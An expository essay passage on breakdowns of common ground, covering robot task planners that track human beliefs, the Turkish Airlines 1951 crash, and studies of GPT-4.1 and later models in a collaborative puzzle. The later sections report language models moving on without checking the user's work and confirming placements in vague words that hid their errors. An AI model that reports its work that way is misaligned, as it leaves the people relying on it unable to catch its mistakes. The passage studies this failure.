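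Klein and colleagues concede a good deal. They agree that working with a machine is very different from working with a person, and they wrote in 2004 that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the Basic Compact. At best, some future agents might join a team in the way a young child can, taking things literally and missing nuances. Their example is a website that gives driving directions. It can find the fastest route or the shortest, but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which streets and landmarks the traveller already knows. (A language model that can ask the traveller about this is a less clear-cut case.)

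Klein and colleagues keep the vocabulary because they think it may help designers build automation that causes fewer surprises. The altitude case shows how. The Basic Compact requires a partner to tell the others before dropping out. A computer cannot take on that obligation, but its designers can, by specifying that the software must alert the pilot, in a way he will notice, whenever it stops applying something he entered. Someone could have written that rule without hearing of common ground. Klein and colleagues claim only that the theory suggests where to look for such rules, and it does that here.

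Clancey's objection is stronger when the audience is pilots. Calling the computer a "teammate" encourages people to expect a teammate's common sense from it, and that expectation misled the pilots here. "Assistant" is only slightly better, since a human assistant would also have kept the limits. Designers could use the language of teamwork without contradicting training that teaches pilots that the computer is a device with a deletion rule.

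Clark thinks that people tacitly know artificial agents are not real agents, and that they treat them as something like fictional characters. In an account he developed with Kerstin Fischer, people pretend they are dealing with a real agent of a nonstandard type and try to build whatever common ground the pretence allows. They can't build much, because a chatbot has no childhood, home town or profession. A nuclear physicist who knows she is talking to another physicist can take quarks for granted, but she has to wonder whether she can do the same with a chatbot.

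Pilots talk about the flight computer as though it were a character, even though a computer with a keypad is less like one than Clark's examples of talking lifts, voice assistants and chatbots. Woods and Sarter collected questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" They also quote a joke that an "agent" is a program with an interface so obscure that its user has to think of it as an odd but powerful person.

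For the breakdown, it is enough that people make assumptions of this kind. The first step requires A to have a false belief about what B has, and B can be a colleague, a computer or an emptied filing cabinet. So the script can describe a person who is wrong about a machine without settling whether the machine has a mind. Clancey's doubts matter more when the machine is A, because a machine with no record of what its partner believes cannot be wrong about those beliefs in the way that Gary was wrong about Dave.

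### Planners that record what a person has seen

Some robots have such a record. Researchers in Toulouse have been developing planning software for robots that share a task with a person. The software works out the robot's actions and predicts what the person may choose to do, since the robot cannot give the person orders. Their earlier version had the first step of the script built in, because it assumed that everyone instantly knew about every action, even one in another room.

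The new planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) replaces this assumption with a separate record of the person's beliefs.

1. It keeps two lists of facts, one for the actual state of the world and one for what the person believes.
2. It uses labels, which a human designer has set, to sort the facts into those a person can see by looking and those he can only infer from having watched the action. If a robot sugars a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he is not paying attention, he will later see that the cup has moved, but not that the coffee contains sugar.
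3. When the robot acts, the planner updates the person's list with the hidden effects only if he was in the same place throughout the action.
4. When the person enters a place, the planner corrects his list for everything he can see there.
5. It compares the two lists. If they differ, it checks whether the person's false beliefs would change which actions he thinks he can take, or what those actions would do. If not, the robot says nothing.
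6. If they would, the planner looks for the fewest facts that would put this right. It tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on, and stops as soon as the errors that remain make no difference. The robot tells the person those facts and no others.

The planner does all this in advance for each choice the person might make, so the finished plan contains the robot's remarks in the right places.

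In their main example, a person and a robot are cooking pasta. Only the robot adds salt to the pot and turns on the stove. Only the person fetches the pasta and pours it in, which he may do once the salt is in and the stove is on. While he is in the next room getting the pasta, the robot does both of its jobs. The table shows what the planner predicts when he comes back. Its last row is an invented addition that shows a false belief that does not matter.

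| Fact | What the person believed on leaving | What he believes after looking round | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stove is on | It is off | It is on | Says nothing, because he can see it |
| The salt is in the pot | It is not | It is not | Tells him, because he will not pour the pasta without it |
| The salt jar is now empty | It has salt in it | It has salt in it | Says nothing, because no remaining step uses the jar |

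If the robot didn't mention the salt, the person would hold the pasta and wait for the robot to add salt, while the robot, having already added it, would wait for him to pour. His waiting would look like patience. If he had still been in the kitchen when the robot added the salt, he would already know, and the robot would say nothing.

Favier and colleagues compared the two planners on this task and on another in which the partners fill boxes with balls, put stickers on the boxes and send them off. Each task had 512 starting situations, and in 448 of them (87.5%) the person began with at least one false belief.

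| | Cooking | Boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner: valid plans | 18.6% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| New planner: valid plans | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New planner: plans in which the robot speaks | 54.9% | 68.8% | 61.9% |

About four-fifths of the old planner's failures came from plans that contained an impossible action, such as fetching pasta that was no longer there. The rest were deadlocks like the one over the salt. Favier and colleagues conclude that the robot does not need to speak all the time, because looking around resolves a major part of the differences. That reading is generous, because even if the robot spoke in every situation where the person started with no false beliefs, the averages imply that it also spoke in more than half of those where he started with some.

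The perfect score shows that the planner's reasoning is consistent, but not that it predicts human beliefs well, because no people took part in the test. The simulated person noticed everything visible, was certain of all his beliefs and accepted whatever the robot told him. The robot always knew the true state of the world. Favier and colleagues also call the planner "myopic", because it has the robot correct any false belief that affects the person's next options, without checking whether the error would eventually harm the task.

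These assumptions still allow the breakdown to happen. Under the third step, a man who is in the kitchen but looking out of the window counts as having watched the robot add the salt. The planner records that he knows, so the robot does not tell him. The robot is now in Gary's position. The man does not know to ask, and his silence gives the robot no reason to correct the record.

### When the person knows that something may have changed

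People who leave a room usually expect things to happen while they are away, so the planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) allows the person to be unsure what has changed. It adds a third model, of what the person expects the robot to do, and uses it to list every state of the world the person would consider possible. The planner also has a stricter rule about watching. In the paper's example, two partners share an experience only if they are at the same table and both attending to it.

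In the example, a red cube and two boxes are on a main table, and a white cube is on another table. Cubes from different tables must end up in different boxes. The person walks over to fetch the white cube, and the robot picks up the red one. As far as the person knows, there are two possibilities, since the robot may have picked up the cube or done nothing. While he picks up the white cube, the robot puts the red one in box 1. Now there are four possibilities, because the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. When he returns, he sees that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, which leaves two. If the boxes are transparent, he can see which one holds it, but if they are opaque, he has to find out which one is empty before he can put the white cube down.

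The robot can tell him, or it can wait for him to ask. If it has a second cube to put away, it can also hold that cube until he is back and then place it in box 1 while he watches, which shows him without words where the cubes from the main table go.

Being unsure corresponds to an ordinary gap in common ground, and being wrong corresponds to the fundamental breakdown. A person who knows that the red cube could be in either box knows what he is missing, so the robot can reasonably wait for him to ask. If he holds the same false belief in every state he considers possible, nothing will prompt him to ask, so the robot has to speak first.

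This extra realism takes a great deal of computing. If the robot has *m* options at each step and can take up to *K* steps while the person is away, and the person has *b* options once they are together again, the number of states to explore can grow in proportion to

*b* × *m*ᴷ.

With three options per step, going from two unseen steps to four raises *m*ᴷ from 9 to 81. In the tests with opaque boxes, planning for two cubes and two unseen steps took about 14 seconds. Planning for three cubes took 16 minutes, which rose to almost three and a half hours when four unseen steps were allowed. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short face-to-face tasks and were still evaluating it with users when they published.

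Later researchers have worked on what the person can perceive. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) includes the person's field of view in the plan, which should help with the man at the window. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) have a robot estimate a teammate's beliefs from its own observations as the two move around a household. They tested the method in a realistic simulation, extended it to a physical robot, and used the estimates to decide how the robot could help. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with an assistive robot and a user who disagree about the state of the world. The 2022 planner does not cover such disagreements, because in its setting the robot was always right.

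### Would such a record have helped the pilots?

A flight computer with this kind of record would have recorded that the altitude limits were deleted and that the pilot believed they were still in force. The false belief matters because a pilot who knew about the deletion would enter the limits again. Under the fifth and sixth steps, the computer should tell him about it.

A simple prompt to keep or delete the limits would do the same job without any model of the pilot. But Woods and Sarter warn against adding an alarm for each problem, because crews then have to pick out the relevant one from many others. A record of what the pilot believes could help, since it would let the computer hold back messages about changes that he already knows about or that make no difference to him.

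The labels in the second step would determine whether the computer held back the right ones. The display changed when the computer deleted the limits, so a designer might well have labelled the deletion as visible to the pilot. The computer would then have recorded that he knew about it, and would not have alerted him. For 16 of the 18 pilots, that record would have been wrong until it was too late to keep within the limits.

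## Turkish Airlines flight 1951: automation that changed mode during the approach

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 arriving from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. As in the simulator study of deleted altitude limits, an automatic system had stopped doing something the pilots relied on it to do, in this case controlling the aircraft's speed. The pilots discovered the problem about 460 feet above the ground.

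The main source is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The first officer, who was flying, had about 4,000 hours' experience in the Turkish Air Force, but this was only his 17th supervised airline flight. The captain was therefore instructing him as well as commanding the flight, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

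### Why the throttle cut power

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The right one worked and supplied the autopilot in use. The left one supplied the autothrottle, a computer that controls engine power by moving the thrust levers. The left altimeter gave a false height of −8 feet and marked it as valid. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had registered a fault.

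Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle in a mode called "retard flare". It enters this mode when

1. the radio height is below 27 feet,
2. the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees,
3. the autothrottle is controlling speed, and
4. the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

As the aircraft lined up with the runway at 2,000 feet, only the fourth condition was missing. Air traffic control had kept it at that height until it was slightly above the normal descent path, so the crew selected a steeper descent to reach the path. That selection met the fourth condition, and the autothrottle cut the power. The crew wanted to descend and slow down, so they expected low power.

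Both pilots' displays now read "RETARD". In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, Dekker (2009) notes that the 737 uses this label for two modes, "retard flare", which was now active, and "retard descent". The engines go to idle in both. In retard descent, the autothrottle normally then switches to a mode that protects against low speed and lets the pilots push the levers forward. In retard flare, it disregards the selected speed, and if a pilot pushes the levers forward and lets go, it pulls them back. The display should have read "MCP SPD", meaning that the autothrottle was holding the selected speed, but Dekker doubts that a pilot so new to the 737 would have had this in mind.

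### The final approach

| Time | Seconds from stall warning | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 98 before | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | The aircraft lines up with the runway |
| By 10:24:23 | 84 before | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | The crew selects a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, "RETARD" appears and the engines go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 61 before | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | The aircraft reaches the descent path |
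| 10:25:10 | 37 before | 900 ft | 158 knots | The crew extends the flaps for landing, then lowers the target speed to 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 24 before | 750 ft | 144 knots | The speed drops below the target |
| 10:25:38 | 9 before | Just over 500 ft | 126 knots | The box around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 0 | 460 ft | Just under 109 knots | The control columns vibrate to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift |
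| 10:25:56 | 9 after | 350 ft | Not given | A pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | 15 after | Ground | Not given | The flight recorder stops |

The crew had many signs that something was wrong. According to the Dutch Safety Board, most pointed to the altimeter, and only "RETARD" pointed directly to the wrong throttle mode.

| Cue | When it appeared | Why the crew may have let it pass |
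|---|---|---|
| A horn warned that the wheels were not down | From above 8,000 feet, 11 minutes before the crash | They were not landing yet, and no manual said that a faulty altimeter could set off the horn |
| The captain's display showed −8 feet | At times during the descent | The first officer's display was correct |
| The second autopilot would not engage | Three minutes before the crash | They needed only one autopilot in that visibility |
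| "RETARD" appeared | At the start of the final descent | They expected the engines to go to idle |
| The captain's guidance bars disappeared | As the aircraft lined up and then reached the descent path | The captain was monitoring and handling the radio, while the first officer was flying |
| An amber light warned of a problem with the speed brakes | During the landing preparations | A green light came on too, and they accepted it after moving the lever in and out three times |
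| The engines stayed at idle after the last flap setting | 37 seconds before the stall warning | The aircraft was still 14 knots above its new target speed |
| The speed fell below the target and the nose rose | In the last 24 seconds | They were going through the landing checklist |
| The speed box flashed amber | In the last 9 seconds | They were finishing the checklist, and the safety pilot was alerting the cabin crew |

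Until the speed fell below 144 knots, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. Dekker argues that they then had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the throttle had not changed mode. People find it hard to notice when something doesn't happen, especially when a machine has so far behaved as they expected.

This accounts for the early cues better than the late ones. A speed of 126 knots with a target of 144 was not normal, and the Board says it is unclear why nobody noticed the speed during about the last 25 seconds. The checklist had distracted all three pilots. Display design may also have contributed. Pilots could recognise a low speed on an older round dial from the angle of the needle, but this aircraft showed speed on a vertical tape, which takes more time and attention to read.

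The pilots knew that an altimeter was faulty. The safety pilot mentioned it during the final descent, and the captain confirmed it. They did not know that the fault affected the throttle, because neither their manuals nor their training covered this. Dekker thinks they may even have believed that using the right-hand autopilot kept the fault from affecting the automation.

The case fits the four-step script if A is the crew, B is the autothrottle and the missing knowledge is the aircraft's true height. The crew assumed that the autothrottle was using a correct height. It was using a false height marked as valid, so there was no warning. The idling engines and the word "RETARD" also reassured the crew, because both fitted their plan. But the evidence of what they believed is indirect, because all three pilots died and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of the autothrottle's mode.

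### An unsignalled departure from the Basic Compact

The throttle's change of mode resembles the special form of the breakdown in which a partner leaves the joint activity without signaling. In Klein and colleagues' convoy example, Alice drives more slowly than she otherwise might and avoids shortcuts that Bob would struggle to follow.

Suppose she decides to drive home alone without telling Bob, but her way home follows the agreed route for another two miles. Bob still sees her car ahead, and he finds out only when she drives past the junction where she should have turned. The crew of Flight 1951 were in a similar position to Bob until the speed reached 144 knots, because a throttle controlling speed would also have kept the engines at or near idle for most of that time. Klein and colleagues note that on a highway it is easier to verify that the compact has broken down than that it still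 holds, since an intact compact looks like "nothing unusual". They add that people are more likely to notice a lapse when their actions depend closely on one another. The crew needed little from the autothrottle until the aircraft reached its target speed, and then they needed more power immediately.

The analogy is imperfect because the autothrottle, unlike Alice, had made no agreement. It applied a landing rule to a false height reading and did nothing equivalent to deciding to leave. As with the flight computer, the designers were responsible for making sure it signaled the mode change.

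The departure was also partly signalled, since both displays showed the mode. But the crew could not tell from "RETARD" alone that the autothrottle was no longer controlling their speed. Similarly, if Alice had flashed her hazard lights to say that she was leaving the convoy, but also used them to say that she was slowing down, Bob would have seen the signal and misunderstood it.

### Silent compensation and a late handover

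The autopilot made the loss of speed harder to notice. It was still following the descent path, and as the aircraft slowed, it kept raising the nose to maintain lift. The aircraft therefore stayed on the correct path as it approached a stall.

Klein and colleagues describe the same problem when ice builds up on a wing or an engine gradually loses power. The automation compensates, but the crew cannot see how much. When it nears its limit, they have to take over a situation that has been getting worse without their knowledge, in what Klein and colleagues call a "bumpy transfer of control". In a well-coordinated human team, the person flying would mention that the aircraft was becoming harder to control, or a colleague might notice the extra effort and ask about it.

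At the handover on flight 1951, the engines were at idle, the nose was 11 to 12 degrees above the horizon and the speed was 107 knots. Within a second of the stall warning, the thrust levers moved about halfway forward. The Dutch Safety Board thinks the first officer pushed them. The captain then called "I have" and took control, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle was still on, so it pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots switched it off almost immediately, but the levers stayed at idle for seven seconds.

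Simulator tests showed that the crew could have recovered by applying full power as soon as the warning began. Instead, the autopilot kept raising the nose for several seconds, until the aircraft stalled 400 to 450 feet above the ground. Recovering from a full stall takes about 500 to 800 feet of altitude.

A second breakdown may have occurred, this one between the two pilots. The captain could have thought that the first officer had already set the power, while the first officer could have thought that the captain had taken over the levers as well as the controls. The Board could not establish whether the captain's hand was on the levers, so this is a guess.

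### Alarms that come too early or too late

Designers often respond to silent automation by adding an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues call this a dilemma, because any threshold makes the alarm sound either too early and too often, or too late. They add that alarms that sound whenever the automation is active annoy people, who usually remove them.

On flight 1951, the landing gear horn sounded 11 minutes before the crash because of the same false height reading that later affected the throttle. The horn was a landing warning, but nobody was attempting to land at the time. The stall warning had a clear meaning, but it came 15 seconds before impact.

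An alarm for every false radio height would probably not have solved the problem. The Dutch Safety Board found 148 false readings in data from 1,143 earlier flights by this aircraft, about one for every eight flights. Nearly all were harmless, so pilots might soon have learned to ignore the alarm.

The Board instead recommended that Boeing and the American and European regulators assess an audible warning of low speed. The timeline shows the choice they would face:

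| Speed that sets off the warning | Time before the stall warning | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 144 knots, the target | 24 seconds | It could sound during small, harmless dips in speed |
| 139 knots, the calculated landing speed | About 20 seconds, if the speed fell steadily from 144 to 126 knots | It could still sound in gusty weather |
| 126 knots, where the box began to flash | 9 seconds | It leaves little time, since the engines took almost 4 seconds to reach full power |

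Even the last of these might have been enough, because the crew could still have recovered when the stall warning began. Choosing between the first two would require data on how often the speed drops that far on ordinary approaches.

### Signals that pilots can feel

Pilots can feel a touch signal without looking away from a checklist. Klein and colleagues describe touch-based cues that Nadine Sarter and other researchers developed to tell pilots what the automation is doing. These cues let pilots stay aware of changes in the background and concentrate only on the unusual ones, without disrupting other tasks. Klein and colleagues consider the cues successful but give no detection rates or response times, so readers cannot tell from their chapter how large the benefit is.

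The falling speed had been on the displays for 24 seconds without a response, but a pilot reacted to the vibrating control column within a second. This comparison is suggestive, but it does not show that gentler signals would work as well, because the vibration is strong, makes a distinctive noise and has only one meaning.

A touch signal can also be misleading. The autothrottle moves the levers, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel it change the power. On flight 1951, the levers moved to idle when the crew expected them to, then stayed there. A vibration at every mode change could have been similarly misleading, because it would have come just as the crew selected the steeper descent, and they could have taken it as confirmation of their own command. The landing mode would have needed a signal that felt different from the rest.

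### Crew monitoring or poor observability?

The Dutch Safety Board attributes the crash to a "convergence of circumstances" that caused it only in combination. The aviation safety reference SKYbrary, in its entry *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, likewise classes the causes under aircraft operation, technical faults and air traffic management. Other accounts put more weight on one part of this combination.

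In an article summarising the Board's findings, the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) stresses the crew's failure to follow procedures, especially their "neglect or dismissal of indications that a go-around was required". In a go-around, the pilots abandon the landing and climb away. Turkish Airlines required one if an approach in poor visibility was not stable by 1,000 feet. This approach was not stable because the flaps were not fully set, the engine power was too low, the checklist was unfinished and the speed was too high.

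The strongest argument for this reading is that a crew could follow the rule without knowing about altimeters or throttle modes. Even a crew that completely misunderstood the automation could have seen that the checklist was unfinished and climbed away safely.

Dekker considers the automation's behaviour and the crew's training more important. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and Turkish Airlines' training at least matched the industry standard. If that training was not enough, he argues, few other airlines can feel safe. He finds no persuasive evidence that the crew rushed the approach or that their teamwork broke down. He also warns against hindsight, since saying what pilots should have done does not explain what they did.

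The Board accepts part of this argument. It cites Flight Safety Foundation research from the late 1990s, which found that crews often landed from approaches that did not fully meet the formal criteria, especially those for power and completed checklists. The crews relied instead on their own ongoing judgment of whether they could still land safely. So although the captain broke the rule by continuing the approach, his decision was not unusual.

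The two sides also differ over how much closer monitoring would have helped. The airline's manual told pilots to call out every change of mode, and nobody on this flight did. But because two modes shared the label "retard", calling it out would have helped only someone who remembered that the display should have shown something else. Poor observability explains the first part of the descent well. The case for better monitoring is stronger for the last 24 seconds, when the speed was clearly wrong and on display.

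### Boeing's reading of the reports

Boeing had known about the fault since at least 2004, when its Safety Review Board discussed two flights on which a false height reading had activated retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because it thought pilots had enough warning to step in.

Boeing later had little reason to reconsider, because pilots seldom reported such events. The accident aircraft's flight recorder covered nine earlier flights, and retard flare had activated wrongly on two of them. Neither crew recorded the problem, because it did not recur on the return flight or they could not reproduce it on the ground. Turkish Airlines' crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned it.

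The lack of reports from pilots resembles the breakdown on a larger scale. Pilots didn't know that a brief anomaly could be a sign of a serious fault, so they had little reason to report it. With few reports, the risk looked smaller to Boeing. The Dutch Safety Board thinks more reports might have prompted a new analysis, but it also says Boeing could have recognised the danger from what it already knew.

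### What changed afterwards

In March 2009 Boeing told crews to monitor their instruments and the automation's modes carefully. Dekker objects that this advice amounts to telling pilots to distrust the machine and "stare harder at it", and that a single failure can still cause the same sequence of events.

Boeing already had software that addressed this failure more directly by comparing the two radio heights and blocking retard flare if they differed by more than 20 feet. New aircraft had come with it since 2006, but it did not work on about 1,200 older ones, including the one that crashed. After the accident, Boeing announced instructions for updating some newer aircraft and began studying whether it could adapt the software for the older ones. But in tests for the Board, the comparison did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

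A Boeing guide contained a rule against using the autothrottle for approach and landing with a failed radio altimeter. In October 2009, the rule moved into the master list of equipment an aircraft needs before it departs. It covers only faults known before take-off, so it would not have helped the crew of flight 1951.

The captain had last been required to practise recovering from an approaching stall about 13 years before the accident, when he qualified on the 737. From July 2009, Turkish Airlines included stall recovery in its regular refresher training, and it added a separate simulator session on stalls at low height. It also began checking its flight data for unstable approaches at 1,000 feet instead of 500.

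In December 2009 the American regulator recommended training scenarios that include the effects of false radio heights. Such training addresses the gap in the crew's knowledge, because a pilot who knows that the left altimeter supplies the autothrottle has a reason to watch the speed when that altimeter reads −8 feet.

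## A puzzle solved with an AI partner: the effect of a shared view

Unlike the autothrottle on flight 1951, which could not ask the crew whether they were about to touch down, a language model can ask its partner a question, answer one, and say that it is unsure. Doing so matters most when the partner cannot see its work. Researchers have tested this with a puzzle from experiments on pairs of people, using the results of those experiments as a baseline.

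### How people manage without a view of the work

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had pairs of Stanford students build ten models from large Lego blocks. In each pair, a director explained to a builder how to copy a finished model that the builder could not see. In 14 pairs the director could watch the builder's hands and blocks, and in another 14 a low barrier hid them. In ten more pairs the director recorded the instructions, and the builder later worked from the tape, pausing and rewinding at will.

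| | Director could see the blocks | Barrier hid the blocks | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds for the builder alone |
| Average words per model | 213 | 450 | Not given |
| Share of time spent checking | 5% | 21% | Not applicable |
| Models with an error | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 | 39 of 100 |

Pairs who lost the view took twice as long and used twice as many words, but they made hardly any more mistakes. Clark and Krych measured checking time on only one of the ten models. If the proportions were the same for the other nine, checking would account for about a third of the extra time.

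One builder behind the barrier had to put a blue block on the four yellow ones farthest from him. He asked whether those were the ones closest to the green block, then mentioned that it was still not attached. When another director could see the blocks, the builder placed the same piece silently, and the director looked at it and went on to the next instruction.

Builders working from recorded instructions could not ask questions. The first builder to use the worst tape got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave it to a second builder, that person got nine wrong. This suggests that the instructions were at fault. The director who recorded them could not see a builder look puzzled or hear a question, and so had no sign that they were inadequate.

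Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, moved this kind of task onto computer screens. A Helper described a pattern of four pieces over an audio link, and a Worker in another room picked them out of eight and arranged them. In the first of three experiments, 12 pairs took an average of 51 seconds per puzzle when the Helper saw the Worker's screen without delay. They took 69 seconds when the view was delayed by three seconds, and 75 when the Helper had no view of the screen. The pairs solved nearly all the puzzles correctly in every condition.

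The shared view helped most with tartan pieces, which are hard to describe. When the Helper could not see, Workers compensated by speaking up more, with remarks such as "I got it" and "done", although their own screens looked the same as before.

### Forty people and GPT-4.1

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people in the United Kingdom each solve a version of this puzzle by text chat with GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. The Helper saw the target pattern of four pieces. The Worker saw 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to pick out the right four and arrange them.

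Half the people played the Helper and half played the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. This made four combinations of role and view, with ten people in each. After a practice round, every pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements, which gave each pair a chance to settle on names for the pieces.

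Pairs with a shared view were more likely to match the target exactly than pairs without one (χ² = 11.57, *p* < 0.001). Neither group became significantly more accurate over the four puzzles.

Without the shared view, the human pairs had taken longer but stayed almost as accurate, because they talked and checked more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 became less accurate and did not write significantly more (*p* = 0.65). The model as Worker and people as Helpers both asked for clarification and made repairs less often. Most messages simply accepted what the partner had said.

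Part of that fall occurs because a Helper who cannot see the board cannot notice a wrong piece and correct it. But partners without a shared view can still check for misunderstandings, as the builder behind the barrier did when he asked about the green block. With GPT-4.1, the partners did too little of this to make up for the missing view.

The people did try to be clear. Some Helpers described a piece in detail from the start, even noting which way a spiral turned. Others borrowed the model's labels. The software gave each piece an identification number that human Helpers could not see, but they could use a number once the model had mentioned it, as one did with "put ID0 on 0,0". The model adapted less and kept using full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when a person would by then have shortened them to "the checkerboard".

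### A question that the model passed over

In one puzzle without a shared view, the model, as the Helper, told the person to put a beige piece with a criss-cross pattern in the top right corner, next to the pink spiral. The person asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see their progress, and then told them to put a light pink piece below the spiral.

The first part of this reply was true and could have led to a repair. The model could not see the board, so it could have asked which piece the person had placed and where. Instead, it moved on to the next piece and treated the last one as settled, although it only had evidence that the person had received an instruction.

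The exchange only partly fits the four-step script. A is the model, B is the person, and the missing knowledge is whether the beige piece was the right one. But the person suspected a gap and asked about it, so there was no silence for the model to misread. The question did not prompt the model to check, unlike Dave's remark about big gaps, which prompted Gary to look at the slides.

People may also stop asking questions when earlier ones go unanswered. They made fewer clarification requests as the puzzles went on, and Poelitz and colleagues speculate that they gave up because the model did not build on their requests. If someone has given up asking, their silence is almost no evidence that they understand.

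A shared view did not solve this problem. In one pair with a shared view, the person asked the model to add a cream piece with horizontal lines, saw the result and told the model to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model added the same piece and the person had to give the same correction. The person could catch the error both times because of the shared view, but the correction never became part of the pair's common ground.

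The finding about accuracy is stronger than the findings about talk, because the researchers analyzed accuracy with a method that accounts for the same person doing several puzzles. They apparently didn't do this when they tested clarifications and repairs. The statistic in those tests, *U*, cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes, which is 100 for ten people against ten. The reported values are 612.5 and 433, so the researchers must have treated several results from each person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They also used another language model, GPT-5.2, to label the messages.

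A doubling in the number of words would probably have shown up, since Clark and Krych found one with only 16 transcribed pairs, but a smaller increase could have gone unnoticed. The comparison with human pairs is indirect because no two people solved this puzzle together by text. Typing a question takes more effort than asking it aloud, which may have discouraged people from checking, whoever their partner was.

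GPT-4.1 was an old model when the study appeared, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models, prompts or interfaces could give different results.

### Newer models that seldom ask

The same researchers tested newer models later in the year in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). They took recorded turns in which a human Helper who could not see the board told the AI Worker which piece to place, and replayed them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They separately asked each model how likely the Helper was to have meant each piece.

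With very detailed instructions, the models made no errors, and their uncertainty was about that of an even guess among three or four pieces. With vague instructions, they chose wrongly 77% of the time, and their uncertainty was equivalent to an even guess among 16. Yet when they saw the board as a picture, they seldom asked the Helper to clarify. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, and GPT-5, which asked most often, on 16.7%.

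The vague turns fit the script poorly if the Helper is A and the model is B. The model could report its uncertainty when the researchers asked, but it usually placed a piece without mentioning any. The Portuguese students in Cramton's study similarly did not mention a gap they knew about.

Other turns fit a fundamental common ground breakdown better. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their reported uncertainty barely changed. Even a model that always told the Helper when it was uncertain would therefore have given little warning of these errors.

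The researchers then asked 210 people to judge recorded placements from the Helper's position. People who saw only the model's original message accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at judging which placements were right. The original messages often repeated the Helper's vague words. If the Helper asks for "the pink piece" and the model answers that it has placed the pink piece, the Helper learns as little as Gary would have from hearing that Dave had "the presentation".

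For another group, the researchers added an exact description of the chosen piece and, on the wrong turns, an expression of doubt. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. If half of all placements were wrong, a Helper's acceptance would then raise the chance that a piece was right from 50% to

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.36) ≈ 67%.

But the researchers knew which placements were wrong and attached the doubts to those. When they instead used the model's own reported uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the doubts without making better decisions. Prompting a model to express uncertainty will therefore help only if the uncertainty corresponds to its actual errors.

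These people judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on what happened next. A live partner might have asked a question, and GPT-5.5 might have answered it well.

### Who does the repairing

The same failure to ask appears in two earlier studies by Shaikh and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues cite. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024) and *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that models take little initiative in grounding and seek clarification less often than people do. Such a model acts as if common ground already exists when it should be helping to build it.

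If the model does not look for misunderstandings, the person has to find them. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026), Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners in large technology organisations. They distinguish three ways of working with a language model. In one-shot assistance, the person makes a request and corrects the output. In "weak collaboration", the exchange goes back and forth like a partnership, but the person must still work out what went wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the model back to the task. In grounded collaboration, the system helps by making its assumptions visible and its mistakes easier to find.

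The practitioners tried to reach that last kind by narrowing tasks, asking the model to restate its assumptions and planning ways to undo its work. The interviews support the claim that the person often has to make the repairs, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether these remedies reduce the person's burden.

People may also be less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believe their partner is an AI rather than a human, as they were in an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) that Poelitz and colleagues mention. This is a problem when the model also generates few clarifying questions, because misunderstandings can then go unnoticed.

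### Coding agents with wrong expectations of each other

Two language models working together can also misjudge what the other is doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. It worked on its own copy and saw only its own assignment, but could message the other agent at any time. The researchers then merged both sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. They had already written a joint solution for each task, so they knew the features were compatible.

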